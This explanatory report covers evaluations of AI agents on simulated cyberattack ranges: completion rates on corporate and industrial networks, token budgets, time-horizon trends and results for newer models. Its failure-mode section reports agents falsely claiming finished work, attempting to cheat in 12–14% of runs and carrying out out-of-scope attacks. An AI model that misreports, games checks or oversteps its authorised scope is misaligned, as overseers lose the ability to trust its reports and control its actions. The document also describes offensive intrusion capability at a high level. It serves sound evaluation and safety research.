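- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the puzzles within a model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes to solve those puzzles.

Newer models improved on all three, and the gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder puzzles. This is strong evidence that models have become better at self-contained problems. AISI uses its ranges to test whether they have also improved at long engagements.

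### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate attack used as an example at the start, takes place on a network of about 20 hosts in four subnets. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent begins with network access but no credentials, and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

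Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the industrial equipment.

Both networks were undefended. The table shows AISI's results from April and May 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per run. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

| Model | Average steps completed, The Last Ones | Full completions, The Last Ones | Full completions, Cooling Tower |
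|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 of 32 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI published the first Mythos Preview result in April, when no other model had finished The Last Ones. In May, a newer checkpoint completed twice as many attacks, but ten runs is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference of three or more successes would occur about 37% of the time. The completion of Cooling Tower is more informative, since no model had managed it before.

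The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's three successful runs on Cooling Tower are limited evidence that models have improved at attacking industrial systems. The first checkpoint and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, so their failures don't show how well they could handle industrial controls. The newer checkpoint must have handled the controls to succeed, but it may have reached them because it was better at ordinary network attacks.

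The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones. That left the range little room to measure further progress by frontier models.

It can still separate weaker models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the record of a run doesn't show whether the agent lacked the skill for one step or the ability to plan over a long attack. Similarly, a rise in the average from 16 steps to 22 shows that the newer model got past some obstacle, but not whether the cause was better memory, an earlier change of course or knowledge of a better exploit.

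### Two figures for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first evaluation, The Decoder reported at the time. A few weeks later, AISI gave the figure as 3 in 10 and did not comment on the change.

The most likely explanation is a second set of runs, perhaps with a different version of the model. The chart published with the later figure labels the curve "GPT-5.5-Cyber", according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI was then offering in limited early access.

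The difference is too small to matter in any case. If a model's true success rate were 25%, two sets of ten runs would give different numbers of successes about four times in five. Both figures are also compatible with the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's 3 in 10, so results on The Last Ones can't show which of the two models was better.

### How the budget changes the result

AISI reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the budget at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks and might have concluded that nothing had changed since 2025.

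These budgets are smaller than they sound, because the count includes everything the model reads at every step. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens before each action can take at most 1,000 actions with 100 million tokens. Full runs were also cheap, costing roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

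McFadyen and colleagues examined whether models were still improving with more tokens when runs reached the 100-million-token limit. They counted a model as levelled off if, at its recent rate of improvement, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point of progress, or about a third of a step. Three of the five models were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off early in the attack, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off with high average progress but short of the attack's end.

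That checkpoint's failed runs were probably stuck rather than short of tokens, though the sample was small and a different harness might have got them unstuck. AISI expects recent models to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and the first checkpoint's curve was still climbing at that limit.

### The cyber time horizon

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. The length of each self-contained hacking task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Just over a third of these times come from timing experts, and the rest are estimates. AISI then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this 80% time horizon was 16 minutes.

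A common form of the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is eight hours, the 80% horizon is four hours when β is 2, two hours when β is 1, and half an hour when β is 0.5. The evaluator can estimate β only if the model fails on a fair number of the longer tasks.

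Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hardly ever failed on AISI's six longest tasks, none of which exceeded 12 hours. AISI's estimates for these two models therefore have very wide upper ranges.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling every year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

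The token budget also affects the estimated horizon. At the frontier in mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation, because it exceeds the longest task AISI listed in May.

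The horizon is good evidence of rapid progress on problems with one target and a flag. But an agent with a 14-hour horizon may not be able to manage a 14-hour engagement, in which it would have to keep track of many hosts and choose its own intermediate goals.

### Zero Energy and the models of late 2026

Zero Energy is the newer range described earlier, in which nobody responded to alerts. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

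The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Active Directory systems, for corporate accounts, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The designers did not plant a route through the network, so the agent had to find one. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator account.

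| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

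This is one of the clearest signs of a shrinking limit in long attacks. All three models had the same objective on the same range, and the range was new, so they could not have memorised a published solution. According to Help Net Security, AISI saw the agents form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A larger budget might have changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap is far too wide to be luck if Sol had more than a few attempts.

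The perfect scores are imprecise because they come from so few runs. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and eleven in eleven with a rate as low as 72%. The results show that GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, but not that it is more reliable.

The range was also easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the agents forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer hosts. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably have used the same opening, so the fault probably doesn't explain the difference between the models. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents starting both inside and outside the network.

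Several other conditions helped the attackers. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had no real users, and its software patches dated from before September 2026. But the NCSC noted that the network may be more secure than many real company networks, Infosecurity Magazine reports. AISI calls the results a minimum estimate of what the two models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

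AISI plans to run Zero Energy with other companies' models. Its list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no range results for Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so they can't yet be reliably ranked against the Astra models on long attacks. AISI's July comparison of an old range with a new one can't support such a ranking either, because its agents had internet access, unlike those on Zero Energy.

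Newer models still have room to improve on other tests. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges built on real systems, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The newer model still failed on 62% of the challenges.

### A verdict on each failure

Range scores measure how often an agent reaches its goal, and they can rise without any change in how it behaves while pursuing it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Each type of failure therefore needs to be compared separately across models.

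In the table, "persistent" means recent models still often fail this way and no like-for-like test has established a general decline. "Moved to longer tasks" means the failure has become rare on short attacks but probably still occurs on long ones.

| Failure | Earlier measure | Later measure | Comparable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 14 of 41 agent submissions in the ARTEMIS study did not count as valid | Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of incomplete file reviews | No: the tasks and definitions differ | Persistent |
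| Lost state | Lost context affected up to 38% of trials in the 2023 PentestGPT study | Forgetting was the main label for 18% of failed runs in the 2026 study of five systems | No: the models, targets and labels differ | Moved to longer tasks |
| Fixation and stalls | GPT-4o gave up early in 65 of 86 failed web attacks in 2024 | Claude Opus 5 gained no foothold in three runs on Enigma in 2026 | No: the targets and harnesses differ | Moved to longer tasks |
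| Unfamiliar company networks | GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs | Largely: same range and objective | Shrinking |
| Industrial and graphical systems | No model completed Cooling Tower before May 2026 | The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs | Partly: earlier runs failed before the industrial stage | Unknown |
| Noise | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on Irregular's evasion challenges | GPT-6 Astra scored 52% | Yes, but for evasion skill, not for noise by default | Unknown |
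| Ignored scope | GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs | GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% | Yes | Persistent |

The conclusion about false claims is the most likely to change. Anthropic gave no rate for the false results in the GTG-1002 attacks, so there is no baseline for real intrusions. For vulnerability research, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026) proposes a measure that could track progress. It rates how much a system does without human help, but credits the system with a level only if most of its results hold up. The paper notes that the best systems reach expert-level accuracy, while some maintainers receive large numbers of invalid reports. False findings may therefore be becoming less common where the agent can prove a flaw. The assessment ends at that proof, so it doesn't cover what happens once an attacker is inside a network.

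The evidence that newer models lose less state is indirect. The agents that completed Zero Energy in every run probably either rarely forgot their credentials or kept finding them again. Most of the clear recent examples of lost state come from weaker models or older harnesses, such as VulnBot running on DeepSeek V4 Pro in the Intentest study. However, nobody has published a count of forgotten facts for the Astra models, and an agent can forget many facts and still succeed.

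Fixation is hard to separate from a lack of skill. Opus 5 kept subdividing the same two attack surfaces on Enigma, while the Astra models adapted to unfamiliar problems on Zero Energy. This suggests that fixation isn't inevitable in long attacks, but the models, harnesses and budgets all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which change overcame it.

The evidence on scope is mixed. The fall from 14.1% to 12.6% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to count as a decline, since it could easily be chance if Sol had about as many runs as GPT-5.4's 475. From Sol to GPT-6 Astra, results improved on one test and worsened on another. Socket describes a simulation in which Astra triggered 34 severe warnings in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, although Astra searched for credentials more often. In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, Astra's rate of completed out-of-scope attacks was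 more than four times Sol's.

StealthBench does not show how noise or damage changes with newer models, because Dawson and Wood ran it only once. Running the same 14 tasks on each new model, with the same judges, would provide a baseline for comparison.

### Are the remaining limits temporary?

The argument that all these limits are temporary starts with forecasts that badly underestimated progress. AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and two models then exceeded the new trend. It also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow.

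Cost and access limits are also shrinking. A typical success cost about 60% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's 2026 tests, leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Weaknesses that evaluators record today may therefore belong to models that few attackers will still choose next year.

Developers can also train against any failure they can measure. If software can detect false claims or requests to out-of-scope addresses, developers can use it to penalise the agent for them thousands of times during training. On this view, honesty and restraint have improved more slowly only because developers began measuring them later.

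The opposing argument is that most of this progress has come where success is easy to recognise. McFadyen and colleagues explain that in AISI's puzzles and in The Last Ones, the agent received a signal showing whether it had reached the objective. An agent that can test an exploit gets a similar signal from the target. But it gets no such signal when it decides whether a report is complete, whether a third party's server is in scope, or whether a week without a visible response means that nobody has noticed the intrusion.

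Results outside hacking suggest that this difference matters. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only about 0.3 points. The models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. These results fit AISI's view that extra computing may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

XBOW found a similar divide within security work when it tested Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that the company rated the model "excellent" or "good" at finding vulnerabilities, but only "fair" at threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) and "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe. XBOW described the model's answers on command safety as technically right but practically wrong. This was one company's assessment of one model, so it doesn't show whether the gap persists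 across models.

AISI's cheating study covered five models of differing ability and found no clear link between capability and the rate of attempted cheating. When asked about their actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train each model, which would explain why greater capability hasn't reduced cheating. If so, better training could reduce it.

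Agents may not always need outside feedback to judge their own work. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, repeated submissions raised scores by 12.4 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct and by 8.4 points when they did not. McFadyen and colleagues found that the feedback had no significant effect on final success there, probably because an agent that can run its own tests can often tell whether its answer works.

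The second argument fits the present evidence better. The limits that have clearly shrunk are those that stop an agent from reaching a goal it can recognise, while the evidence on honesty and restraint is mixed. This is partly because researchers have so rarely measured honesty and restraint on the same test, and a few good comparisons could overturn the conclusion.

One such comparison would test successive models on two versions of each hacking task, one where the target confirms success and one where the agent must decide for itself when it has finished and what it has proved. If newer models improved on the first version but the gap between the versions stayed the same or widened, their judgment would be lagging behind their skill. McFadyen and colleagues compared these two conditions in mathematics, medicine and programming, but had to leave out hacking because AISI had collected those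 results only with confirmation of success switched on.
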